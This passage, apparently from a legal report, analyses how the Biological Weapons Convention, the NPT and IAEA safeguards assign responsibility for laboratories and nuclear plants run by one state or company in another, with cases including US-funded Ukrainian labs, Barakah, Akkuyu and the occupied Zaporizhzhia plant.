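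The 2006 review conference reaffirmed the call for parties to regulate their nationals' actions abroad, and the parties have since extended it to companies. The declaration of the Eighth Review Conference in 2016 calls on parties to adopt measures that apply to actions taken anywhere by "natural or legal persons" of their nationality, still on the conditions that their constitutions allow it and that the measures conform with international law. The Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, could not agree on a new article-by-article declaration, so the 2016 wording still stands.

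| Text | Whom or what it covers | Does it cover a company's laboratory abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-bloc draft, September 1969 | Everyone on a party's territory, and its own people and companies elsewhere | Yes |
| Soviet-bloc draft, March 1971 | A party's own people and companies | Yes, since the clause has no territorial limit |
| Article IV | Activities within a party's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere | Uncertain, unless the state controls the work |
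| Review conference, 1991 | Adds citizens abroad, as an invitation | No |
| Review conference, 2016 | Adds citizens and companies abroad, as a call to act | Yes, if the constitution and international law allow |

The 2016 text goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention on companies, but it does not define when a company has a party's nationality. A firm might therefore still avoid the rule by forming a subsidiary in the host state.

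### How much weight do these declarations carry?

A review conference cannot amend the treaty by declaration, but it can affect how lawyers interpret it. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means or how to apply it, and any later practice that shows they agree on its meaning. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a conference decision, including one adopted by consensus, can count as such an agreement if it expresses agreement in substance on interpretation, whatever its form.

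The declarations of 1991 and 2016 meet the requirement of form more easily than the requirement of substance. In them, the parties called on one another to take the further step of covering their nationals abroad where their constitutions allowed it. They did not agree that "under its jurisdiction" *includes* the acts of nationals abroad, which would have been an interpretation of Article IV. The 2016 sentence lists the two separately, saying that measures should apply anywhere under a party's jurisdiction or control *and* to its nationals. A party that has no law for its companies abroad is therefore ignoring a recommendation but probably not breaking the treaty.

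The recommendation can still help a home state that does legislate. If a host state that joined the consensus protests that a law on foreign branches is extraterritorial, the home state can answer that the host itself called for such laws. The host could cite the words "in conformity with international law" and dispute whether the company is a national of the home state, but it would have trouble objecting to the principle. The home state can't use this answer against a host outside the treaty, which was not part of the consensus.

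Like the declarations, the parties' practice does not show agreement, partly because little of it is on record. From 1980, the review conferences invited parties to send the UN the texts of their laws. When researchers looked for these texts in 1991, they learned that the UN had mislaid the file in New York. That year's conference introduced an annual form on which parties could report their laws by ticking boxes. By 1 June 1992, fewer than twenty parties had responded, even counting those that only ticked "nothing to declare" on the cover sheet. The returns ranged from thirty pages of American legal texts to a few ticks from Finland and Mongolia.

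Other UN texts do not fill the gap either. The UN disarmament office's guide to implementing the convention (UNODA, 2023) lists "establishing appropriate jurisdiction" among the penal measures, but it has no formal status and imposes no further obligations. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) legally requires all states, including those outside the convention, to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring biological weapons, or from financing such work. However, the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* notes that the resolution has no provisions on jurisdiction. A host state that never joined the convention must therefore ban private biological weapons work on its soil, but the resolution does not expressly require the home state to extend its ban to its company's laboratory there.

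### The protocol that the parties never adopted

The convention has no inspectorate and does not require parties to declare their laboratories. From 1995 to 2001, a group of its parties tried to negotiate a protocol that would add an inspectorate and mandatory declarations. They had to decide which government would declare a laboratory that one state had in another. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains their working text of January 1999, with square brackets around unsettled wording.

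Each party would have declared listed activities and facilities on its territory "or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control", "regardless of the form of their ownership or control". The first "control" means a state's control over a place, which determines which government makes the declaration, while the second means an owner's control over a laboratory, which does not affect who declares it. Because the duty would have depended on place, a host state would have declared a foreign company's laboratory in the same way as a local one. The company's home state would have had nothing to declare unless it controlled the site.

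The negotiators had more trouble with a place on one party's territory that was under another state's jurisdiction or control, such as a laboratory on a foreign military base. One bracketed option would have exempted the host from declaring it, and another would have made the host report only that it existed. The negotiators had also not decided whether these options should apply when the controlling state was outside the protocol. If the exemption had applied in that case, nobody would have had to declare the laboratory.

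The host would at least have had some claim to information. In one version, it could obtain information about facilities on its soil that another party "owned or controlled". In the other, the party with jurisdiction or control would give the host a copy of its declaration when filing it. The mention of ownership in the first version could have mattered, since a government can own a laboratory in a foreign city without any control over the land in the sense of the Namibia opinion.

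The text also used "jurisdiction or control" for visits by inspectors. If they selected a facility, the organisation could ask the party with jurisdiction or control over it for copies of relevant regulations. The state receiving the visit would usually be the one where the facility was located, as with a company's laboratory in an ordinary business park. At a foreign base, it could be the state that held the base.

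One proposal on defensive research came closest to dealing with funding. It distinguished a "government facility", which a government wholly or partly owned or operated, from a private facility that only received government funds for the work. A party would have fully declared government facilities above a certain amount of staff time, but for the larger funded facilities it would have provided only a list and some general information.

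Even that lighter duty would have applied only to facilities that the proposal defined as rooms or structures on a party's territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control. A government that paid for research in a foreign institute would not have had to list the institute unless it also had jurisdiction or control over the place. Under the IAEA's rule on nuclear research, by contrast, state funding counts as a link wherever the work happens.

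The protocol never became law. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The 1999 text, particularly its bracketed passages, cannot show what all the parties thought Article IV meant. But it does show that negotiators attached the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to a place when they had to turn it into a reporting duty, even though the 1971 wording fits an activity better. The choice was practical, because a reporting duty needs a specific location and someone who can give access to it, and it need not imply that Article IV has the same limits.

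### American-funded laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022, Russia opened a formal dispute over US funding of laboratories in Ukraine. Since 2005, the US Defense Department had paid for equipment, building work and research at these laboratories through a programme that began as an effort to secure weapons materials in former Soviet states. By its own account, the department had spent about $200 million in Ukraine and supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites.

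After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological weapons programme in these Ukrainian laboratories and Ukraine of allowing it, in breach of Articles I and IV. Russia produced contracts and project papers that listed the Defense Department as the funder. It also cited the 2005 cooperation agreement, under which Ukraine was to share copies of dangerous strains with the United States.

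The United States and Ukraine denied this. They said that Ukraine owned and operated the laboratories, and that American help went to disease surveillance and the safe storage of germs. This was peaceful cooperation, which Article X of the convention encourages. The United States added that Russia had once accepted assistance from the same programme. In March 2022, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The UN also had no mandate or technical capacity to investigate the claims.

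Russia used both procedures the treaty offers. It obtained a formal meeting in Geneva in August and September 2022 under Article V, which requires parties to consult one another about problems. The parties discussed the complaint but reached no consensus on the outcome. In October, Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no party had done before, and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

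Neither the vote nor the meeting settled whether paying for a laboratory puts its work under the payer's control. The governments mainly disagreed about what the laboratories did, and the answer would have decided most of the case. If the work was peaceful, nobody broke the treaty, whoever was in control. If Ukraine was making weapons with American help, the United States would have broken Article III, which forbids a party to assist any state "in any way" to manufacture them, and Russia would not have needed to prove American control. If American officials were making the weapons themselves, Article I would have applied to them directly.

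Article III forbids a party to transfer banned items to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. A government might fund a private institute abroad, without sending it germs or equipment, and the institute might then start work on a weapon. Whether the government has broken the treaty may depend on whether the work was under its control or whether the institute was in effect acting for it.

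The closest court ruling suggests that funding alone does not amount to control. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that even a decisive role of this kind did not make the rebels' acts its own. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the acts took place. The court was deciding whose acts they were, whereas Article IV concerns what a state must prevent, so a lower standard might be appropriate. Still, reading "under its control" as "paid for by it" would be a considerable stretch, especially as the drafters could have mentioned funding and did not.

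The terms attached to the money would be better evidence. A funder that chooses the experiments, approves each stage, receives the results first and can stop the project has considerable control over the activity, even if the host state owns the building and employs the staff. A funder that only buys freezers and pays for training has very little. The contracts Russia presented could have been relevant for their terms, but evidence that the Defense Department was the donor does not establish who directed the research. Ukraine's ownership of the laboratories was a strong answer to a claim that the United States controlled the place, but only a partial answer to a claim that it controlled the activity. To answer the second claim, the two governments also had to rely on their statement that Ukrainians ran the work.

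At the Ninth Review Conference in December 2022, the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including compliance and verification. At the end of 2024, the group failed to agree on its first two proposed bodies, one to review advances in science and the other to organise international assistance. Neither body would have ruled on who controls a laboratory. The Ninth Review Conference told the group to finish before the Tenth, due no later than 2027.

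## Do nuclear safeguards follow a state's activities into another country?

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves it unclear whether a state's duty depends on control of a place, an item or an activity. Article III(1) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) is clearer, requiring each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities within its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". Safeguards are accounting and inspection by the IAEA, and nuclear material is essentially uranium, plutonium and thorium. The words "carried out" can only describe an activity, so such a party that controls a reactor in another country must accept safeguards on the fuel inside it, even though it does not govern the land.

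The treaty leaves the details to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. The model for these comprehensive safeguards agreements, usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number, repeats the formula in paragraphs 1 and 2. In the first, the state undertakes to accept safeguards on the material, and the second gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to it. As written, a state's agreement therefore covers any plant it controls abroad. In practice, inspectors work under the agreement of the state where the material is, and the controlling state's agreement rarely matters.

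### How "by it" became "under its control"

By the summer of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not on who would inspect western Europe. Six countries there, including West Germany, Italy and France, had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to inspect those without nuclear weapons. On 1 September, Roshchin, the Soviet ambassador in Geneva, offered a compromise text under which safeguards would apply to peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, "or carried out by it anywhere". The text appears in a formerly secret history of the negotiations that the U.S. Department of State released in 2018.

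The history is misleading in calling this a Soviet draft. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalled that he wrote the draft for the American delegation and then revised it with two Soviet diplomats. Neither delegation had permission to change its position, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet negotiator, tells the same story in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. He adds that the trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow spoke of the "Roshchin plan" and the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, called it the "Foster plan", after the head of the American delegation. By these accounts, the phrase "carried out by it anywhere" could have come from either side.

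Read literally, the phrase might cover any foreign project in which a state took part, even as a junior partner. The Americans understood it more narrowly. Foster told Washington that the phrase meant "ownership amounting to clear control, or complete domination of the activity by other means". In October, the United States told its NATO allies that it would seek an understanding limiting the phrase to facilities under a party's "dominant and effective control". It wanted to keep the words because it thought them necessary to prevent evasion of the treaty. It also pointed to similar language in the test-ban treaty of 1963, which forbids parties to take part in banned nuclear tests "anywhere".

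The allies were worried about plants in France. The treaty would not require states with nuclear weapons to accept inspectors, and France did not intend to join. If Belgium controlled a plant in France, Belgium would have to accept safeguards there, but France could refuse to let the inspectors in. According to the U.S. Department of State history, the Belgian observer, Albert Willot, feared that Euratom would oppose the treaty by arguing that its members could no longer build and control plants on French soil, in conflict with their obligations under the Euratom treaty. Willot preferred the Soviet interpretation, which exempted facilities in France. The Soviets had already told the Americans that they did not expect IAEA safeguards at a joint Franco-German facility in Grenoble.

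The negotiators considered several other wordings. The Dutch and the Germans wanted the clause to stop at "under its jurisdiction", with no mention of activities elsewhere. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, thought the Soviets might accept a clause limited to activities in other states without nuclear weapons. In September, the American delegation suggested "under its jurisdiction or control", close to the formula in other arms control treaties. It preferred this to an express exemption for France, which would have raised awkward questions about uninspected plants in states with nuclear weapons. In late October, experts from the Euratom countries drafted a remark doubting whether a state could legally promise safeguards "anywhere", but not all five governments adopted it.

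On 2 November 1967, Fisher gave Roshchin a new American draft with the words now in the treaty, "carried out under its control anywhere". According to the U.S. Department of State history, the change was meant to meet the allies' objections. Fisher refused to add an understanding that "anywhere" excluded states with nuclear weapons. He explained that a party that controlled a facility abroad should use that control to see that safeguards were applied, but that without control "there is no way, whatever we may write into the Treaty", of achieving that. This was a sensible answer to the Euratom experts, because a home state can at least promise to use whatever power it has over a plant abroad.

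Moscow accepted the new phrase on 18 November but continued to argue about the IAEA's role in western Europe. The two governments presented the complete article on 18 January 1968. Shaker reports in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) that it did not change after that.

The new wording narrowed the duty by excluding states with only a small share in a foreign plant, since a minority partner helps to carry out a project without controlling it. But it may have widened the duty in another way, because "by it" suggests work done by the state itself, whereas "under its control" could also include work by a private company that the state directs.

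Within two weeks, the Italian foreign ministry asked how the clause would treat governmental and private activities, and Italy's representative at NATO warned that the wording might drive nuclear work into countries outside the treaty. The United States replied that it had not intended to make a new distinction. It said the clause would cover activities outside a state's territory or jurisdiction only if the state controlled them, but added that states presumably had some control over private nuclear activities, for example through export licences.

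That example is hard to reconcile with "dominant and effective control". A government that licenses exports can stop a shipment, but it does not run the plant that receives it. If a licence were enough, almost every reactor with imported parts would be under the exporting state's control. Fisher's explanation suggests a better test: whether the home state has enough power over the plant to make it accept safeguards. Fisher also gave Roshchin the example of jointly owned Euratom facilities in Belgium, and Roshchin apparently accepted that the new phrase covered them. This is weak evidence about the meaning of control, because Belgium would have been responsible for those facilities anyway as the territorial state.

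These explanations are good evidence of what the American drafters meant, and the Soviet reply suggests that Moscow could accept it. But they were all confidential, and most governments joined the treaty without having seen them, so they are weaker evidence of what the parties as a whole agreed.

### Inspectors count material where it is

Between June 1970 and March 1971, an IAEA committee with more than 50 participating countries drafted INFCIRC/153 to turn Article III into working rules. Bunn notes that the Euratom members had considerable bargaining power because they had signed the treaty but put off ratifying it until these rules were acceptable to them.

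Under the resulting system, safeguards apply directly to nuclear material and follow it from one facility to another. Each state keeps accounts of the material it holds and reports changes such as arrivals, shipments and losses to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with each facility's records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. The difference between the recorded quantity and the quantity found is called "material unaccounted for", and a difference that is too large needs an explanation.

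The accounts do not depend on who owns the material. Under an ownership test, no state would have been responsible for the fissionable material for peaceful uses in western Europe because, according to the U.S. Department of State history, Euratom owned all of it.

When one state exports nuclear material to another, responsibility for the material passes to the recipient. Under paragraph 12 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA ends safeguards under the exporting state's agreement once the recipient has assumed responsibility. Under paragraph 91, the two states arrange the point at which responsibility transfers, which must be no later than when the material reaches its destination. A state does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory or travels on a ship flying its flag.

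Paragraphs 92 to 97 set out the procedure. For shipments above a set quantity, the exporting state must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping. Shaker explains that this gives inspectors time to identify the material, measure it and seal it if necessary. The importing state also gives notice, so that inspectors can check the material when it is unpacked.

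Suppose a company from State A makes reactor fuel at home and ships it to a power plant that it owns and runs in State B. Neither state has nuclear weapons, and both have safeguards agreements. Before the shipment, A accounts for the fuel, and inspectors check it under A's agreement. After the fuel arrives, B takes over the accounting, and inspections take place under B's agreement. A no longer has to account for the fuel, even though the company still owns it and decides how to use it. If the company later sends the used fuel home, responsibility passes back to A.

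This arrangement has the usual advantage of a test based on location, which is that B can let the inspectors in. It also keeps the international accounts accurate. If A listed the fuel because the company was its own, and B listed it because the plant was on its territory, the IAEA would count the fuel twice and might not notice if someone removed an equal quantity elsewhere.

Even the exception for Euratom is based on territory. As Shaker describes it, Euratom's agreement with the IAEA treats the territories of the member states without nuclear weapons as a single area. These states must give the IAEA advance notice of shipments out of the area, but not of transfers within it.

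The transfer rules do not cancel the promise in paragraph 1. If State A's government controlled the plant in B, A would still have undertaken to accept safeguards on the material there. But safeguards already apply under B's agreement, so applying them again under A's would achieve little. The most practical reading is that the home state has a back-up duty, which it meets without doing anything as long as the host state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

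### Where "control anywhere" can still matter

The back-up duty could become important if the host state is outside the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan are, because such a host has no comprehensive safeguards agreement to cover a plant on its territory. If a home state without nuclear weapons controlled a plant there, it would have to either get the host to admit inspectors or give up control of the plant.

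Usually, however, another rule would already require safeguards at the plant. Article III(2) forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved will be under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In Shaker's example, a non-party has its own uranium but imports equipment for a reactor, so the plutonium produced in the reactor must be under safeguards. The control clause would make a difference only if the plant used neither material nor specially designed equipment from a party.

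Timerbaev recounts that in 1992 and 1993 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to export only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This made plants of this kind even less likely, though China was not then part of the agreement and the suppliers made an exception for India in 2008. But a home state that runs a plant abroad would normally bring in some of its own equipment or fuel, and Article III(2) would then apply anyway.

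The host might instead be a party that has nuclear weapons, which was the problem with France in 1967. On Fisher's reading, a West German-controlled plant in France would have needed safeguards, while on the Soviet reading it would have been exempt. The treaty's text supports Fisher's reading, because "anywhere" has no exception. The home state would still need the host's consent to an inspection. The problem is smaller now that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements that let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian facilities.

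Control could also matter for material outside every state's territory, but few examples depend on it. West Germany's nuclear-powered merchant ship, the *Otto Hahn*, sailed the high seas in the 1970s, but West Germany had jurisdiction over it as the flag state, so the question of control did not arise. Most reactors at sea are in warships, and Article III(1) covers only peaceful activities. INFCIRC/153 allows a state to take material out of safeguards while using it to power a submarine, after making arrangements with the IAEA. That leaves rare cases, such as a reactor at an Antarctic base, and plants that a foreign army has seized.

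The clause also affects the safeguards obligations of states with little or no nuclear material. Shaker points out that every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement, even if it has no nuclear material within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. Such a state can add a protocol that suspends most of the agreement until it has more than a specified quantity of nuclear material. If it took control of a power reactor abroad, it would arguably lose that suspension, even if it still had nothing to inspect at home.

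### Barakah and Akkuyu

The Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates has four South Korean-designed reactors. In 2009, a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) won the contract to build them. In 2016, KEPCO agreed to take an 18% stake in the companies that own and operate the plant, leaving 82% to the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation.

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are both non-nuclear-weapon parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Emirati agreement, in force since 2003, applies to the Barakah nuclear power plant because the plant is on Emirati territory. South Korea makes fuel for the plant, and safeguards responsibility for each shipment passes to the Emirates no later than its arrival.

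South Korea's agreement, in force since 1975, would also be relevant if the activity at Barakah were under South Korean control. The South Korean state owns just over half of KEPCO, directly and through a state bank, so it probably controls the company. But KEPCO owns less than a fifth of the plant. The Emirati regulator licensed the operating company, and the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation owns most of its shares. South Korea's role is therefore well short of "dominant and effective control". Under the September 1967 wording, someone could have argued that South Korea was helping to carry out the activity through its state company, but the November wording largely rules that out.

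Russia's position at Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, is much stronger. Under a 2010 agreement between the two governments, Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, finances, builds, owns and operates the four-reactor plant. The project company is Turkish, but Russian organisations must always hold at least 51% of its shares. A nationality test might not cover a subsidiary formed under Turkish law, but the control test in Article III(1) does not depend on where a company was formed. Russia's role fits Foster's description of "ownership amounting to clear control".

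The duty in Article III(1) does not apply to Russia, because it binds only non-nuclear-weapon states and the treaty recognises Russia as a nuclear-weapon state. Russia's safeguards agreement, in force since 1985, is voluntary and lets the IAEA choose which plants to inspect from those Russia offers. Turkey's agreement, in force since 1981, is the one that applies to Akkuyu. Article III(2) does bar Russia from supplying fuel or specially designed equipment unless the material is under safeguards, and Turkey's agreement meets that condition.

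Turkey would have to notify the IAEA before sending a large shipment of used fuel from Akkuyu back to Russia. If the IAEA was not going to inspect the fuel in Russia, Turkey would have to arrange for Russia to confirm the transfer within three months of accepting responsibility for the fuel. The IAEA would then end safeguards on the fuel under Turkey's agreement. The fuel might therefore not be under safeguards in Russia, even if the same Russian corporation ran the facilities in both countries.

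Neither plant therefore shows how far a home state's duty extends. Russia controls Akkuyu but, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no duty under Article III(1). South Korea has that duty but lacks sufficient control over Barakah. A test would require a state without nuclear weapons to own and run a plant abroad. Even then, few problems would arise while the host had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. If that agreement ended, the home state would have to use its control of the plant to keep the inspectors there, but the host would have the police and could expel the plant's staff.

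### Research that involves no nuclear material

Accounting for nuclear material does not reveal research done without it. Engineers can test the rotor of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, for example, without putting any uranium in it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded by seeking more information about nuclear work as a whole. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state has to accept separately from its safeguards agreement.

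Article 2.a.(i) of the protocol requires a state to describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material, and to say where it takes place. The fuel cycle includes enrichment, making fuel, running reactors and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The requirement does not cover basic science or medical uses. It applies to research "carried out anywhere" if it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state.

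This is a state-link test, and any one of the four links is enough. If a government paid a foreign university to develop centrifuges, it would have to report the work even if the university chose the methods and owned the results. Article III(1), by contrast, would cover the work only if the government controlled it. Funding is also easier to establish than control, because the government's own files would contain the contracts and payment records. These features make the clause a possible model for an AI agreement.

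Article 5 of the protocol takes into account the home state's lack of enforcement power abroad. If the state cannot give inspectors access to a reported research site, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For example, it might hand over the contract and technical reports or ask the host state to allow a visit.

The rule for private research is weaker. Article 2.b.(i) covers research with none of the four links to the state, but only if it takes place inside the country and concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes containing plutonium or other weapons-usable material. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. The drafters seem to have recognised that a government may not know about everything in private laboratories, even on its own territory.

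| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Inside the state | In another country |
|---|---|---|
| The state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or has it done on its behalf | The state must report it | The state must report it |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the listed wastes | The state must make every reasonable effort to report it | The home state need not report it |
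| Other private research, such as work on reactors | Neither clause requires a report | Neither clause requires a report |

The most serious omission is private research abroad on enrichment or reprocessing. A company could use its own money to develop centrifuges at a laboratory in another country. Its home state would not have to report this under either clause, even if the company was formed there and all its engineers were citizens of that state. If the host state had an Additional Protocol, it would have to make every reasonable effort to report the research. If the host state had no Additional Protocol, no state would have to report the research. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap for companies abroad.

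The phrase "specifically authorized" may partly fill this gap. If a home state requires its companies to get approval for each enrichment project abroad, and it approves the centrifuge project, it has arguably authorised that research specifically and has to report it. An ordinary business licence would not be specific enough. But the protocol does not oblige states to make companies seek approval for private research abroad, so a state that requires fewer approvals may have less to report.

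The research clause could apply at Barakah even though South Korea does not control the plant. If the South Korean government paid KEPCO to develop a new fuel design there, without using nuclear material, South Korea would have to report the project under its own Additional Protocol, in force since 2004. If KEPCO did the same work on its own initiative, the duty to report would depend on whether the state's majority shareholding made the research "controlled by" South Korea. The protocol does not define "controlled", and a state can own most of a company's shares without directing its research.

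## Who answers when one state holds or runs a site in another?

Turkey invited Rosatom to Akkuyu, and nobody disputes that the plant stands on Turkish soil. Responsibility for a site is harder to assign when the host never agreed to the foreign presence, or agreed not to interfere with a foreign army, because one state then has title to the land and another has power over it. Russia has held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine since 2022, and the IAEA still has to verify the fuel there. Around 2000, the United States kept landmines in allied countries that had promised to destroy every landmine under their "jurisdiction or control".

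### A Ukrainian plant under Russian management

Russian troops occupied Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, in March 2022. That autumn Russia declared that it had annexed the surrounding region. It also claimed the plant as federal property, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Russia Claims to Federalize Ukrainian Nuclear Plant*. Rosatom set up a company to run it. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, so the work is mainly cooling, maintenance and guarding the fuel.

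Most of the staff did not come from Russian nuclear plants. Bellona (2026), an environmental group that follows Rosatom, compared the published figures. Russia reported 4,376 employees in May 2026. The IAEA's total of about 5,000 included 600 contractors, so the two counts roughly agree. Only 90 to 100 people were on loan from Russian plants, though some of them worked in the control rooms.

Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor, also inspects the site. In June 2025, IAEA staff learned that the regulator would carry out inspections before licensing two reactors whose Ukrainian licences were about to expire. Ukraine's envoy in Vienna, Yuri Vitrenko, rejects this role. He said in a statement carried by Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 21* that all nuclear facilities in Ukraine fall under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the Ukrainian regulator. In practice,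 Russia controls both the place and the activity, since its soldiers hold the site and its managers direct the work.

The IAEA nevertheless inspects the plant under Ukraine's comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1998, and its Additional Protocol, in force since 2006. Ukraine itself had told the IAEA that it was no longer in control. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) recounts that Ukraine filed a special report on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion, stating that it "has lost control over nuclear material" at Chornobyl. Safeguards agreements require such reports after unusual events in which material may have gone missing. Ukraine filed another on 4 March about every facility at the Zaporizhzhia site, and a third in July about three smaller locations in the south-east.

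Losing control did not end Ukraine's duties, because Article III(1) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers material on a state's territory even if someone else controls it. Ukraine therefore remains the state that must accept safeguards on fuel its own officials cannot reach. The rule is less harsh in practice because the IAEA's members have addressed their demands to Russia rather than blaming Ukraine for the obstacles.

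Accepting Russia's claim would also have weakened verification, because inspections at Zaporizhzhia would have depended on Russia offering the plant under its voluntary agreement. Respect for Ukraine's title and the need to keep inspecting were therefore both reasons to apply Ukraine's agreement. The case does not show which would prevail if they conflicted, for instance if the occupier had a comprehensive agreement and the occupied state had none.

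### How the IAEA justifies its choice

The IAEA bases its position on a UN General Assembly resolution of 12 October 2022, with which it says it complies. The resolution declared that Russia's "attempted illegal annexation" of four Ukrainian regions had no validity in international law. When the IAEA mentions Rostekhnadzor, the Russian regulator, it repeats this point in a footnote so that the mention does not look like recognition.

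The IAEA's governing bodies have taken the same view of the plant. In November 2022, its Board of Governors refused to recognise Russia's attempt to take ownership. In September 2023, the General Conference of all member states called for the plant's return to the Ukrainian authorities, consistent with its Ukrainian licence, so that inspectors could work effectively under Ukraine's safeguards agreement. The passages that the IAEA quotes establish whose territory the plant stands on, which is enough to identify the agreement that applies, but they contain no analysis of the words "jurisdiction" and "control".

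Russia does not accept that the Zaporizhzhia plant is in another state. It has reported on the plant under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which makes each party answerable for civil nuclear power plants under its jurisdiction, so filing a report amounts to claiming the plant as Russian. In their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine's civil nuclear installations* (2026), ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European nuclear regulators, called this reporting "irregular" and insisted that the plant could restart only under Ukrainian control and a Ukrainian licence. One member of ENSREG did not join the statement.

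When the General Conference adopted another resolution in September 2026, the Russian foreign ministry called it legally void and said it challenged Russia's territorial integrity. Russia would carry out none of its provisions, according to *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. The ministry added that most delegations had either declined to support the text or not voted.

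That last point has some force. Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha* reports that the resolution received 63 votes, in a body of about 180 members. The previous year's vote was 62 to 7, with 46 abstentions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine, 2025). But a state that abstains has not accepted Russia's title, and the small number of votes against suggests that few governments wanted to defend it.

American support has become less certain. In March 2026 the United States voted for the first time against a Board resolution on Ukraine's nuclear safety, which passed by 20 votes to 4 with 10 abstentions. HotNews.ro's *SUA, vot alături de Rusia și China împotriva unei rezoluții*, citing Reuters, reports that Washington thought the resolution would not help bring peace. The resolution concerned attacks on the Ukrainian power grid, so the vote is not evidence that the United States regards the plant as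 Russian.

### Inspectors still need the occupier's permission

Ukraine's title determines which agreement applies to the plant, but Russia controls physical access to it. The General Conference acknowledged this in September 2024, when it called on Russia to give the IAEA's team unrestricted access until Russia returned the plant to Ukraine. That request is consistent with the Namibia opinion on control without valid title.

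The IAEA has kept a team at the plant since September 2022, and safeguards inspectors usually serve on its missions in Ukraine. Cameras, seals and unattended monitors also send data to its headquarters. In the summer of 2025, the IAEA received all the data these devices collected and used satellite images to prepare for on-site inspections. It reported no sign that anyone in Ukraine had diverted nuclear material or produced it in secret.

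The team has had more trouble assessing safety and military activity. In the first months of 2026, it could not visit the western part of any unit's turbine hall because of an assessment by Russian security personnel. It saw armoured personnel carriers and armed men but no heavy weapons, though it could not rule out heavy weapons in areas it could not enter. Bellona also reports that the team noticed some employees spoke less openly when security staff were present. These limits matter less for nuclear accounting, because the reactor fuel is not in the turbine halls.

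Ukraine considers the arrangement much worse than that. Its nuclear safety official Korikov told RBC-Ukraine that the IAEA team gets access only by prior arrangement, which gives those in charge time to hide the plant's true condition. He has an interest in discrediting Russian management, but the IAEA confirms that its access is restricted. In July 2025, the plant's management did not approve the team's request to see a training centre after a reported drone attack.

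The team's travel route also has legal implications. Its members normally arrived through Ukrainian-held territory, but for a changeover in early 2025 they travelled through Russia. A journalist asked the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, whether this made Russian control look legitimate. He answered that he "could not take risks with the lives of my experts" and that political considerations were out of place (World Nuclear News, *Grossi*, 2025).

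Grossi has to negotiate with both governments over the electricity the plant needs for cooling. In June 2026, his staff watched Russian and Ukrainian crews clear mines and repair a power line that crosses the front, under a ceasefire he had negotiated. On 25 November the plant lost all external power for the 28th time since the invasion, and the IAEA was negotiating its ninth local ceasefire, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). It was also talking to both states about diesel for the emergency generators. The IAEA recognises only Ukraine's title to the plant, but it relies on Russian-appointed managers for basic facts. The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* notes that the agency's information on the generators' fuel tanks came from the plant's management.

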